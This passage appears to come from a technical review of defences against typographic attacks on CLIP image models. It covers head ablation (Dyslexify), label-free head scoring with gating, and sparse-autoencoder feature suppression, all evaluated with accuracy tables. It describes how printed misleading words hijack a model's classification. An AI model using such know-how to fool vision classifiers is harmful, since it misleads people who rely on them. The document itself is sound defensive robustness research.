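| ViT-bigG | 72.9% (+11.9) | 68.3% (+20.0) | 69.1% (+21.8) | 78.6% (+16.7) | −0.3 |

Switching off these heads raised object accuracy in every model on every dataset. On ImageNet-100-typo, it restored 72% to 73% of the accuracy lost to the attack in four of the models and 60% in ViT-G. At most a tenth of the heads therefore account for most of the lost accuracy.

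The search used labelled ImageNet-100 images with overlaid words to choose which heads to remove, so the photographs are a more independent test. The average gain over the five models was 13.5 points on RTA-100, 17.8 on PAINT and 19.4 on Disentangling, compared with 20.1 on the overlaid images. Much of the protection evidently carries over to real scenes, although the gain was smallest on RTA-100, the largest of the three photograph sets.

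Results on the smaller datasets don't rank the models reliably. A gain of 21.8 points on PAINT means 24 more correct answers out of 110. On Disentangling, which uses eight attack words, the gains range from 17 more correctly classified photographs for ViT-G to 56 for ViT-B.

The choice of images for the search matters too. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, repeated Dyslexify with attention scores from 0.1% of ImageNet's training images. Average object accuracy on the three photograph sets was 1.5 to 3.1 points below the original results, but individual models changed a great deal. On Disentangling, ViT-H fell from 72.2% to 53.9%, while ViT-G rose from 67.2% to 75.6%. Hufe and colleagues' remark that small samples give nearly the same heads may hold for samples of the same images, but anyone who applies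 the method with other data should retest the resulting model.

Hufe and colleagues also printed wrong names on photographs of dishes, from Food-101, and of aircraft. They had used neither set to choose the heads. Ablation raised object accuracy on food by 20.2 to 28.7 points. The gains on aircraft were much more uneven, from 3.5 points in ViT-G to 16.3 in ViT-bigG. Part of the reason is that these models classify aircraft poorly even without an attack. ViT-G gets only about 44% of the clean pictures right, so there is less accuracy to restore. Still, its object accuracy after ablation was just 27.7%, so most of the loss remained.

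### Where the clean losses appear

The paper's abstract reports a loss of less than 1% in clean accuracy, but that figure is for ImageNet-100. In ViT-L, the revised ablation lowered accuracy by 1.74 points on clean aircraft pictures and 1.17 points on clean food pictures, compared with only 0.24 points on ImageNet-100.

ViT-L also lost the largest share of its heads, and results from the original version of the method suggest that this caused the drop in aircraft and food accuracy. That version removed 13 heads from ViT-L instead of 29, and accuracy on both aircraft and food rose very slightly. The additional heads therefore seem to help ViT-L tell similar aircraft or dishes apart. The search could not detect this because its stopping rule depends only on clean accuracy on ImageNet-100. A user with a different task could run the search with clean images from that task. Removing the longer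 list of heads improved object accuracy from 61.6% to 71.0% on RTA-100 and from 69.1% to 76.4% on PAINT, but lowered it from 65.0% to 60.6% on Disentangling.

Even so, removing the heads improves ViT-L's average accuracy if more than about 1% of ImageNet-100 images contain an attack word. The threshold is about 4% for food and 15% for aircraft, where accuracy improves less under attack and falls more on clean images. These thresholds apply only to object recognition. Ablation also removes much of the model's ability to read, as the team intended, and they advise against it for applications that depend on text.

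### A test on skin lesions

Hufe and colleagues also applied the method to WhyLesionCLIP, a CLIP model for images of skin lesions. They typed misleading words on images from four medical collections, using three common fonts. For one of these, ISIC2019, the model only has to decide whether a lesion is benign or malignant. It has to choose among eight diagnoses for BCN20k and seven for HAM10k.

| Collection | Clean, original | Clean, heads off | Attacked, original | Attacked, heads off |
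|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 77.80% | 77.47% | 55.19% | 70.92% |
| Melanoma | 84.10% | 84.40% | 62.10% | 81.40% |
| BCN20k | 31.99% | 32.49% | 19.65% | 26.46% |
| HAM10k | 35.66% | 40.20% | 19.48% | 24.42% |

The words cut accuracy by 22 points or slightly more on the first two collections, which left the model barely better than guessing on ISIC2019. Ablation restored 15.7 points on ISIC2019 and 19.3 on the melanoma images, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. This suggests that specialised reading heads remain when developers adapt CLIP to a narrow field, and that removing them can still work as a defence.

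On HAM10k, ablation barely reduced the effect of the attack, which lowered object accuracy by 16.2 points in the original model and 15.8 in the protected one. Accuracy under attack rose by 4.9 points with ablation, but clean accuracy also rose by 4.5, so nearly all of the gain may come from a general change in the model's answers. On BCN20k, ablation halved the drop caused by the attack. The model's clean accuracy on both collections is also too low for dependable diagnosis, with or without the defence.

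Medical images can contain text that no attacker added, such as the letter "R" that often marks the right side of the body on X-rays. The team's probes, trained to identify overlaid words, did better on WhyXrayCLIP, a sister model for X-rays, than on the lesion model. The team suspects that markers in the training images taught the X-ray model to represent text more strongly, which could make it more vulnerable to attack. Attacking the X-ray model would test its vulnerability more directly than probing it.

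## Can single text features be turned down with sparse autoencoders?

Switching off an attention head removes everything it adds to the class token, including any information about the object. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a short list of active features, lets a defender zero out only the features that respond to writing.

### More features than neurons

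CLIP's neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, but the model can still distinguish these concepts if each has its own direction and few of them occur together. Suppose two neurons represent three features. "Dog" has the direction (1, 0), "car" has (−0.50, 0.87) and "writing" has (−0.50, −0.87). The second neuron's activation rises for cars and falls for writing, so switching it off would affect both.

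A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the three features from the two neurons. Its encoder turns an activation *x* into a much longer list of feature activations *f*, and its decoder rebuilds *x* from that list:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function σ either sets negative values to zero or keeps only the *k* largest values (a "top-k" autoencoder). Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $n_j$ of one feature. Training minimises

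$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises the sum of the feature activations, which keeps most of them at zero. Top-k autoencoders can omit this second term. Training needs no labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

### Setting a feature to zero

Suppressing a feature takes four steps:

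1. Encode the activation *x* as a list of features.
2. Set the chosen features to zero.
3. Decode the remaining features.
4. Pass the result to the rest of the network in place of *x*.

The reconstruction is never perfect, so the defender also has to decide what to do with the error, $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$. With the error added back, the new activation is the old one minus the chosen features *F*:

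$$x' = x - \sum_{j\in F} f_j\,n_j$$

Suppose an image shows a dog and some writing, each at strength 1. The activation is then (0.50, −0.87). A simple encoder that measures how far the activation points in each direction gives "dog" 0.5, "writing" 0.5 and "car" 0, so it underestimates both the dog and the writing.

| Activation | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | −0.87 |
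| Rebuilt from the features | 0.25 | −0.43 |
| "Writing" at zero, error left out | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| "Writing" at zero, error added back | 0.75 | −0.43 |

Leaving out the reconstruction error removes the writing but also halves the dog's strength. Adding it back restores the dog to full strength, along with half of the writing. A trained encoder can make the error smaller, but whatever error remains must still be either left out or added back.

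### Which features can change CLIP's answer?

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on every layer of CLIP's ViT-B/32, using ImageNet. Each one expands a token's 768 numbers into 49,152 features.

To measure how much control a feature gives, they set its activation to a fixed strength on all patches and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. A feature's steerability is, in essence, the sum of the squared changes, averaged over images:

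$$S_f = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\sum_{v}\big(\tilde{P}_{i,v}-P_{i,v}\big)^2$$

A feature's score is close to 1 if it moves nearly all the probability to one word, and about 0.1 if it spreads the probability evenly over ten words. The team counted features that scored above 0.1 as steerable. In a sample of 12,000 features from the last layer, 1,322 (11%) were steerable, and about 100 moved all the probability to a single concept. One of these made CLIP answer "dragon" for any image.

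Individual neurons were steerable about as often as features, but the features gave access to more words because the dictionary contains far more of them. A quarter of the last layer's features (about 12,000) gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words, compared with about 50 for a quarter of its neurons (192).

However, being able to steer the model with a feature is weak evidence that turning the feature off would work as a defence. The test turns a feature up to a strength of 150, whereas a defence turns it off. A feature that can force the answer "dragon" when turned up may contribute little on ordinary images.

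### The test against written words

To find text features, Joseph and colleagues compared ImageNet-100 images with copies that had an attack word printed on them. They selected every feature whose average activation was higher on the attacked copies by more than a threshold τ:

$$F = \{\,j : \mathbb{E}_{\text{attacked}}[f_j] > \mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}[f_j] + \tau\,\}$$

They then added any feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above λ with that of a selected feature. They chose τ = 1 and λ = 0.2 using validation images, and the resulting set contained 495 features, about 1% of the dictionary. The similarity rule is loose, since two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.2 are 78 degrees apart.

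Setting these features to zero in the last layer gave the following object accuracies.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Text features at zero | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell by 0.7 points. If accuracy on attacked images rises by 6 points, as on RTA-100, the defence raises overall accuracy when more than about a tenth of all images carry an attack word.

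Suppression alone beats the prefix only on PAINT, where one percentage point corresponds to about one photograph, although the paper claims state-of-the-art performance. Combining the two works better because the prefix changes the class descriptions and suppression changes the image embedding, but nearly all of the combination's advantage over the prefix alone comes from the Disentangling dataset, which uses few attack words.

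The undefended model averages 61% on these photographs, compared with 46.8% for the ViT-B/32 that Azuma and Matsui tested. The two papers may have used different weights or label lists, so only comparisons within each paper are safe. The typographic test also has no control that sets random features or ordinary neurons to zero, so it can't show how much of the gain depends on the sparse dictionary. Subtracting the average difference between attacked and clean activations might work as well.

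### The best layer for text is unknown

Joseph and colleagues report that suppression works best in the middle layers, but they tested text features only in the last layer. The finding comes from two other tasks, in which a misleading cue hurts accuracy on some group of images. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, hair colour misleads the model about gender. Suppressing features for blond hair raised accuracy on the worst group from 77.8% to 81.1%, with the best results in layers 7 and 8 (layers are numbered 0 to 11). For waterbirds and landbirds on mismatched backgrounds, layer 2 was best, but accuracy rose only from 22.4% to 24.6%. When the team accepted losses of up to 4% in other groups, the best layer was 9 for CelebA, with 86.7% accuracy, and 5 for the birds, with 36.6%.

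They suggest that cues spread across the image, such as backgrounds, are easier to remove in early layers, before they mix with other features, while local cues such as hair are easier to remove later. Writing is usually local, which would favour removing it in later layers. The class token also begins to activate many more features around layers 6 and 7, in the half of the network where Hufe and colleagues' probes began to detect the attack word.

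Suppressing features in the last layer resembles projecting the embedding, because only the class token still affects CLIP's output at that point. Unlike projection, suppression subtracts each feature's direction only as much as that feature is active in the image. Working in an earlier layer would give the defender access to the patch tokens before attention heads copy the word from them.

### Text features on images nobody attacked

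Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, looked for features that influence CLIP's answers on ordinary photographs. They trained top-k autoencoders with 30,000 features on the class token after the last layer, allowing 64 active features per image. They then estimated what each feature contributes to the similarity *y* between an image and a description:

$$R_j = y - y\big|_{f_j=0} \approx f_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial f_j}$$

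The approximation avoids rerunning the model for every feature. In ViT-L/14, the team found features for image captions, watermarks and the shape shared by the letter O and the digit 0. Others responded to brands, including car logos.

To find mistakes, they worked with ViT-B/16 and a fifth of ImageNet's training images. For each class, they measured how much every feature normally contributes on images of that class. Then, in images of other classes that still matched the class name well, they flagged features whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above normal. After inspecting the flagged cases by hand, they identified 232 failure modes. Writing in the image accounted for 21 of them, ambiguous words such as "crane" for 76, compound nouns for 78 and other misleading correlations for 57. This shows that CLIP relies on writing even when no one has placed it there to mislead,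 though these counts of recurring patterns don't give the share of CLIP's errors that writing causes.

Longer class descriptions reduced the problem. Dreyer and colleagues measured how often CLIP gives a true image of a class a higher score than a misleading one. For images with writing, combining sentence templates such as "an image of a …" with fuller class names raised this rate by about 12 points, with a standard error of 3. They suspect that the few letters that match the image count for less in a longer description. Linear classifiers trained on the image embeddings also performed better on images with writing than CLIP's text descriptions did. The embedding evidently contains enough information to separate many of these objects from the words, which supports defences that change what the image embedding is compared with.

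The study didn't switch off its text features as a defence, but its results cast doubt on choosing features by activation alone. In the two larger models, some highly active features contributed nothing to the correct answer or worked against it. Ranking text features by their effect on the answer might therefore yield a set smaller than 495 that does less damage to clean accuracy when switched off.

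### What the dictionary misses

Joseph and colleagues trained a top-k autoencoder on the last layer that uses 64 active features and captures 78% of the variance in the activations. A defender can't suppress any text information in the remaining 22% by turning down these features. Allowing more active features captures more of the variance but makes the description less sparse. For the MLP output of layer 5, an autoencoder with 368 active features per token captured 77% of the variance, and one with 1,841 captured 98%. But 1,841 features are a poor summary of the activations, which contain only 768 numbers per token.

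The paper doesn't specify whether the autoencoder's reconstruction error was added back during suppression. But in the portrait test, setting random features to zero changed overall accuracy by at most 0.3 points, whichever layer and autoencoder the team used. Reconstructions alone would probably have changed accuracy more, since they lose 17% to 32% of the variance for the general-purpose autoencoders with 64 active features. This suggests that the team added the error back. If so, the small loss of accuracy on clean images is less surprising, and some of the attacks that still succeed may work through the error.

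Leaving the error out creates a different problem, because the reconstruction alone can change the model's performance. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), whose software toolkit *Prisma* includes more than 80 trained autoencoders, found that reconstruction sometimes even lowers the model's loss. A fair test would therefore also run the autoencoder without suppressing anything.

Larger encoders seem harder to reconstruct with dictionaries. Liu and colleagues trained dictionaries on whole attention layers, which left 7% to 9% of the variance unexplained in ViT-B/16 and 11% to 21% in ViT-H/14. Each feature also drew on many heads at once, a problem they avoid by training a separate dictionary for each head.

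### Words, logos and the choice of images

A feature can still mix a word with an object. If a feature responds to a car maker's badge, suppressing it may keep the maker's name written on a bicycle from misleading the model, but it may also make real cars of that brand harder to recognise. Dreyer and colleagues found that the images that most strongly activate a feature usually look very different from one another. This could mean that the feature mixes several concepts, or that it responds to one thing, such as writing, that appears in very different scenes.

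Features for single words pose the opposite problem, because a rule based on averages tends to miss them. With 100 possible attack words, each appears on about 1% of the attacked images. A feature that responds to only one word would need an activation of about 100 on those images to raise the average by 1, the threshold that Joseph and colleagues used. Such features seem to be common. When Liu and colleagues added 100 different words to images, they found that for 69% of the text features in the last layer of ViT-B/16, at least half of the ten most activating images contained the same word. The similarity rule may catch some of these features, but an attacker can choose a word that never appeared in the selection images.

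The results on handwritten notes show that features chosen with typed words can carry over to real scenes, but the change of data was modest because the objects were still everyday ones. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), a robustness audit of vision-language models, found that the pattern of active features shifts markedly between ordinary ImageNet images and unaltered photographs that are difficult for models. A threshold set on the ordinary images may therefore select the wrong features elsewhere.

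### Studies from 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the typographic test of Joseph and colleagues. Liu and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because of problems with code availability. They suggest that suppressing features without a causal analysis of the heads performs at best about as well as Defense-Prefix. That judgement rests on the published figures, which cover one small model and one layer, so it is too early to treat this performance as the method's limit.

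Related methods edit features for other purposes. *TEVI* (2026) uses a caption to choose which features of a CLIP image embedding to mask, in order to improve image-text matching. It fails on images with a patch pasted in from another picture, which suggests it may also struggle with pasted words. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) identified 1,070 features that respond to written text in a multimodal language model and tested removing some of the strongest. It studies control over reading and doesn't test CLIP classification under attack.

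Suppressing text reading may not require a dictionary of features. In *Where Vision Becomes Text*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) compared a multimodal model's activations on photographs with and without their text, and found that a single direction accounted for 72.9% of the variance in the differences at one layer. Removing a handful of such directions strongly suppressed reading. If CLIP's class token has a similar structure, subtracting a few directions could replace a dictionary of 49,152 features, but it would not be possible to suppress a word while sparing a logo.

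## Can the reading heads be found without labels and muted only when text appears?

Dyslexify needs labelled images to choose heads, and it chooses them by their attention rather than by what they pass on. It then keeps those heads off for every image. In 2026, Bohan Liu and colleagues at the University of Virginia published two methods that address these problems. The first, accepted at ECCV, scores heads by the content they extract from text patches and needs no object labels. The second, from November, can also leave a head on until its output is unusually strong.

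### Scoring the content a head passes on

When a head updates the class token, it gives each token *j* a weight $a_j$ and computes a vector $v_j$ from that token. The head's output is the weighted sum of these vectors, $o = \sum_j a_j v_j$. In the ECCV paper, Liu and colleagues pick a direction *u* in the space of these vectors and measure how strongly each token's vector points along it, $V_j = v_j\cdot u$. The same measure for the head's output is the weighted average $F = \sum_j a_j V_j$.

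They then calculate how *F* would change if the head paid slightly more attention to token *j*:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(V_j - F)$$

Here $s_j$ is the attention score before the softmax. Extra attention to one token takes attention away from the others, so it raises *F* only if $V_j$ is above the head's current average, which is *F* = 0.50 in this invented example.

| Token | Weight $a_j$ | Strength along *u*, $V_j$ | Attribution $a_j(V_j-F)$ |
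|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| First text patch | 0.30 | 0.90 | +0.12 |
| Second text patch | 0.10 | 0.70 | +0.02 |
| Dog patch | 0.20 | 0.60 | +0.02 |
| Grass patch | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.06 |

The normalised text attribution score sets negative values to zero, averages the rest over the text patches and over the other patches, and leaves out the class token:

$$\text{score} = \frac{M_{\text{text}}}{M_{\text{text}}+M_{\text{other}}} = \frac{0.07}{0.07+0.01} = 0.875$$

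Dyslexify's attention score for this head would be 0.50, because half of the weight on the patches falls on text. Any other head with the same weights would also get 0.50, whatever it extracted. Suppose one of these heads had strengths of 0.10 for each text patch, 1.00 for the dog and 0.50 for the grass. Its average would be 0.34, and both text patches would fall below that, so its text attribution score would be 0.

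A single direction provides little information about a head, however. Reversing *u* flips every sign in the last column and lowers the first head's score from 0.875 to 0. Liu and colleagues therefore average the score over many directions and images.

### Why random directions might be enough

The ECCV method draws the directions at random, 16 for every dimension of a head's output, so a head with 64 dimensions gets 1,024 directions. A sparse autoencoder could also supply them, but it would need training first.

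The team compares this to a lottery. Suppose that writing has its own direction *c* in the head's output, and that a text patch contains it with strength α, mixed with unrelated content ξ. The patch's strength along a random direction is then

$$v\cdot u = \alpha\,(c\cdot u) + \xi\cdot u$$

For most random directions the unrelated content drowns out the writing, but a few happen to line up with *c*. If one direction succeeds with probability *p*, the number of directions needed to get at least one success with probability *P* is

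$$K \ge \frac{\log(1-P)}{\log(1-p)}$$

With *p* = 1%, 299 directions give a 95% chance of at least one success. Working inside a single head raises *p* because the head's output contains less unrelated content than the whole residual stream.

How large *p* really is depends on the strength of the interference. For *N* tokens, and without any safety margin, the team's estimate is

$$p \approx \exp\left(-\frac{4\log N\;\lVert\xi_{\max}\rVert^2}{2\alpha^2}\right)$$

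where $\xi_{\max}$ is the strongest unrelated content in any patch and α is the strength of the writing in the weakest text patch. ViT-B/16 has 197 tokens. If the interference is as strong as the writing, *p* is about 0.003%, and a 95% chance would take more than 100,000 directions. A draw of 1,024 is enough only if the interference is below about three-quarters of the strength of the writing. Nobody has measured whether that is true of CLIP's heads.

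The lottery argument also doesn't match how the method uses its directions. It shows that one good direction may exist among the samples, whereas a head's score is the average over all of them. That average has a simpler meaning. For a random direction in *d* dimensions, the expected positive part of the attribution is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;a_j(V_j-F))\big] = \frac{a_j\,\lVert v_j - o\rVert}{\sqrt{2\pi d}}$$

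and the direction has dropped out. What remains is the attention weight multiplied by the distance between what the head extracts from a patch and its average output. The published score averages ratios, so the equation describes it only approximately. Still, it suggests that a head gets a high score if it attends to text patches and extracts something distinctive from them, even if none of the random directions represents writing.

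### Muting fifteen heads in ViT-H/14

To score the heads, Liu and colleagues printed random text along one edge of each of 1,280 ImageNet images. They needed no labels because they knew where they had put the text. They scored every head in the last fifth of the layers and selected those at least *z* standard deviations above their layer's average (*z* = 1 by default). They then muted the selected heads by attention reweighting with α = 1.

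The table shows the effect on RTA-100 and on clean ImageNet-100 images.

| Model | Attack success | Object accuracy | Clean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 30.8% → 12.6% | 56.3% → 68.7% | −0.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | 39.0% → 21.2% | 54.6% → 68.9% | −0.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | 42.0% → 14.4% | 53.4% → 76.2% | −0.9 |
| ViT-g/14 | 45.8% → 23.4% | 50.3% → 68.8% | −0.5 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 32.5% → 15.3% | 61.0% → 75.7% | −0.7 |

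In ViT-H/14, muting the heads reduced attack success by 27.6 points but raised object accuracy by only 22.8. The remaining 4.8 points went to answers that matched neither the written word nor the object, whose share rose from 4.6% to 9.4%. Muting removed most of the word's influence, but the model didn't always classify the object correctly afterwards.

Object accuracy also rose in all five models on the Disentangling and PAINT photographs, though the smallest gain was 7.7 points, for ViT-L/14 on PAINT. In another test, an image-editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit, added a wrong class name to 5,000 ImageNet-100 images as a neon sign, speech balloon, street sign, billboard, engraved plate, three-dimensional lettering or watermark. Object accuracy on these images rose by 16.7 to 22.5 points. The team had chosen the heads using plain text at the edges of images, so the defence carries over to quite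 different lettering.

The number of muted heads depends on the threshold. For ViT-H/14 on RTA-100, a separate sweep gave these results:

| Threshold *z* | Heads muted | Object accuracy | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 53.4% | 42.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 4 | 66.5% | 27.1% | 83.9% |
| 1 | 15 | 76.3% | 15.4% | 83.3% |
| 0.5 | 24 | 75.9% | 14.0% | 83.2% |

Muting four heads produces more than half of the gain in object accuracy, with no loss on clean images. Muting the next eleven adds most of the rest. Muting nine more lowers attack success slightly but doesn't improve object accuracy further. A user who can't accept any loss on clean images could therefore stop at *z* = 2 and still get substantial protection.

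Scoring the heads took 7.5 seconds for ViT-B/16, 24 seconds for ViT-H/14 and 45.7 seconds for ViT-bigG/14 on one Nvidia A100 processor. Hufe and colleagues needed almost seven hours for ViT-H, even on a faster processor, but they searched with many more images than necessary, which exaggerates the difference between the methods. The ECCV times also exclude tuning the threshold, which requires some labelled attacked images if the user doesn't accept the default.

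Because the directions are random, accuracy varies with the seed. Over four seeds, the standard deviation of object accuracy was at most 0.2 points on RTA-100, but it was larger on the small photograph sets. ViT-bigG/14 averaged 75.0% on PAINT with a standard deviation of 3.7 points, so the 79.6% in the paper's main results comes from a favourable draw.

The method searches only the last fifth of the layers, so it skips some heads that attend strongly to text, including the layer 6 head with the highest attention score in ViT-B. The defence works without muting that head, perhaps because much of the text information it extracts can affect the label only through later heads.

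### A dictionary for each head

In the November paper, Liu and colleagues replaced the random directions with learned features. They trained a sparse transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts a later activation instead of rebuilding its own input. Each head's output $x_i$ goes through its own encoder $W_i$, and a shared decoder uses all the resulting features to predict what the attention layer writes to the residual stream:

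$$z = \sigma\big([W_1x_1,\dots,W_hx_h] + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{o} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function σ keeps the 128 largest features and sets the others to zero. Because each encoder receives the output of only one head, every feature belongs to a known head. In a dictionary for the whole layer, the head that contributed most to a feature typically supplied only 10% to 14% of it, compared with 6% to 8% if all heads contributed equally. The separate encoders make the predictions somewhat worse, leaving 9% to 12% of the variance unexplained in ViT-B/16 and 14% to 26% in ViT-H/14.

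The team then scored each feature in two ways. One was the text attribution score, with the feature's encoder vector as the direction. The other, the Clarity Score, needs no added text. It is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings $e_i$ of the *N* images that activate a feature most:

$$\text{CS} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues introduced the Clarity Score in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) to estimate how easily a person can see what a network component responds to. If a feature responds to mallards, the images that activate it most all show ducks and have similar embeddings, so its score is high. The images that most activate a text feature share little except writing, so its score is low. In ViT-B/16, two text features scored 0.23 and 0.27, while two object features in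 the same layer scored 0.70 and 0.72.

Liu and colleagues score each head by averaging the Clarity Scores of its features, then mute heads that score more than one standard deviation below the mean for their layer. This selection uses only unlabelled images and requires no threshold tuning on attacked images.

The two scores agree about which heads carry text, at least in late layers. Heads with low clarity tended to have high text attribution in all 29 late layers examined across five models. In early layers, the relationship fluctuated around zero. The evidence for agreement is less independent than it looks, because both scores come from the same dictionaries and layers of one model aren't separate samples.

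Liu and colleagues also compared the clarity scores with each head's effect on the attack, which they measured by muting the late heads one at a time and recording how much object accuracy recovered. The rank correlation (1 is a perfect match) was 0.712 in ViT-B/16 but only 0.404 in ViT-H/14. Ranking by clarity identified 83% of the most influential quarter of heads in ViT-B/16 and 46% in ViT-H/14. These figures come from scoring with 50,000 images. With 1,000, the correlations were 0.553 and 0.374.

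The defence worked well despite the weaker ranking. Muting the low-clarity heads together raised ViT-H/14's object accuracy from 39.4% to 86.2% on Disentangling, the largest gain in the paper. As with Dyslexify's greedy search, a head's effect on its own may poorly predict its effect in a group.

### Muting a head only when its output is large

So far, the selected heads stay muted for every image. The November paper adds a gate that decides separately for each head and image. It uses the length of the vector that head *i* adds to the class token,

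$$\varphi_i(x) = \lVert a^{i}(x)\rVert$$

where $a^{i}(x)$ is the head's contribution for image *x*. From ordinary images, Liu and colleagues estimated the average length $\mu_i$ and its standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The gate mutes the head only if

$$\frac{\varphi_i(x)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i} > \theta$$

If a head's average is 2.0, its standard deviation is 0.5 and θ = 1, the limit is 2.5. An output of 2.3 passes through unchanged, but an output of 3.1 exceeds the limit, so the gate mutes the head. The check takes little computation because the model has already calculated most of the values the check uses.

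The ViT-B head that Hufe and colleagues studied gives the idea some support, because it puts more weight on the image patches when the image contains writing. But a large output is only indirect evidence of text, because the gate would also respond to an unusual object that produced a large output in the same head.

The table compares constant and gated muting, averaged over the five models. "Generated text" refers to the images edited with Qwen-Image-Edit.

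| Heads muted | Clean accuracy | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Low clarity, always | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Low clarity, gated | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% | 74.8% |
| High text attribution, always | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |
| High text attribution, gated | 81.2% | 69.4% | 73.0% | 70.5% | 76.2% |

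For heads chosen by clarity, the gate reduces the average clean loss from 1.0 to 0.2 points (the rounded accuracies in the table differ by 0.1). It keeps about 85% of the protection on the photographs and 97% on the generated text. A better result on generated text is expected, because the team chose θ for each model on half of those images. For heads chosen by text attribution, the average clean loss was only 0.4 points without the gate, and the gate reduces it to 0.3.

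Most of the gate's average benefit comes from one model, ViT-bigG/14. Constantly muting its low-clarity heads lowered clean accuracy by 3.3 points in the main evaluation and by 2.9 in another that used half of the clean images. (The abstract gives a maximum loss of about 1%, which holds only for the other four models.) The gate reduced the loss to 0.4 points in both evaluations, but it also lowered object accuracy from 74.7% to 70.6% on RTA-100 and from 83.1% to 74.4% on Disentangling. Based on the clean and RTA-100 results, gating is more accurate overall than constant muting unless more than about 41% of images carry an attack word. For ViT-H/14, where constant muting lowers clean accuracy by only half a point, the threshold is about 15%.

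Choosing different heads can work about as well as adding the gate. Liu and colleagues selected heads in ViT-bigG/14 by text attribution and muted them constantly, which lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points. Object accuracy was about 5 points higher than with gated low-clarity heads on RTA-100 (75.8%), about 3 points higher on the generated text (80.3%), and 7.5 points lower on Disentangling.

The paper describes the gate's loss on clean images as close to zero. On half of the clean images, the 95% confidence interval for the loss included zero for every model and both selections. The full evaluation is more precise, and two of its intervals excluded zero, so there are probably small but real losses of 0.5 points for ViT-g/14 with text attribution and 0.4 points for ViT-bigG/14 with clarity.

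The gate can also mute heads when an image contains no text. The chosen θ values range from 0.25 to 1.5. If a head's output followed a bell curve, it would exceed a threshold of 1.5 on 7% of ordinary images and a threshold of 0.25 on 40%. Four of the ten combinations of model and selection use 0.25, so some of their heads may be muted on a large share of images without writing. The tuning favours low values because it maximises accuracy only on attacked images. It also requires object labels for those images, so adding the gate gives up part of the advantage of choosing heads without labels.

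Liu and colleagues tried a finer gate that acts on patches instead of heads. They averaged each head's text features into one direction and used it to look for the patches that contain writing, but this didn't restore object accuracy. They explain that many features respond to particular words, so averaging them cancels most of the signal. Probes for individual features located the text much better. These results suggest that, in CLIP, a single direction per head can't replace a whole dictionary of features.

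### Would random heads do as well?

Muting any late head might weaken an attack simply by disturbing the part of the network where the word reaches the class token. To test this, Liu and colleagues drew twenty random sets of late heads for each model, each with as many heads as the clarity selection had chosen. The table shows changes in points, and the attacked images are those with generated text.

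| Model | Low-clarity heads, attacked | Random sets, average | Random sets, best of 20 | Random sets, average on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +18.6 | −5.1 | +11.8 | −11.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | +14.6 | −0.8 | +11.7 | −8.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | +23.3 | +7.9 | +16.5 | −4.3 |
| ViT-g/14 | +18.5 | +4.8 | +16.4 | −3.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | +12.8 | −3.7 | +12.6 | −8.9 |

The selected heads beat every random set in every model, and muting random heads does far more harm on clean images, where one random set lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy by 62 points. But in ViT-bigG/14, the best random set came within 0.2 points of the selected heads, so a few more draws might well have produced a better set. Selecting heads by text attribution is safer for that model, with a gain of 18.0 points. In ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14, even an average random set helped against the attack, which suggests that many late heads in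 these models carry some information about the word.

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) used a stricter control in *Head Pursuit*, a study of language and multimodal models. Each of their ten random sets had the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set and shared no heads with it. In the language model Mistral-7B, reversing the sign of the output of eight selected heads was enough to make answers that name countries noticeably worse, while the random sets had no significant effect. Liu and colleagues drew their random heads from all the late layers together, so a random set could include some of the selected heads, which would make it a better defence, or concentrate on a layer that object recognition depends on, which would make it a worse one. Sets matched by layer would show more clearly how much the choice of individual heads matters.

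### Is the dictionary necessary?

The November paper also ranks heads without a dictionary, directly by how much of their attribution falls on text. This ranking predicted the heads' individual effects better than the text attribution score with a dictionary did, with rank correlations of 0.654 against 0.569 in ViT-B/16 and 0.403 against 0.350 in ViT-H/14. In ViT-H/14, it did almost exactly as well as the Clarity Score. Liu and colleagues concede that such simple rankings are as good for choosing which heads to mute, though they did not test this one as a defence.

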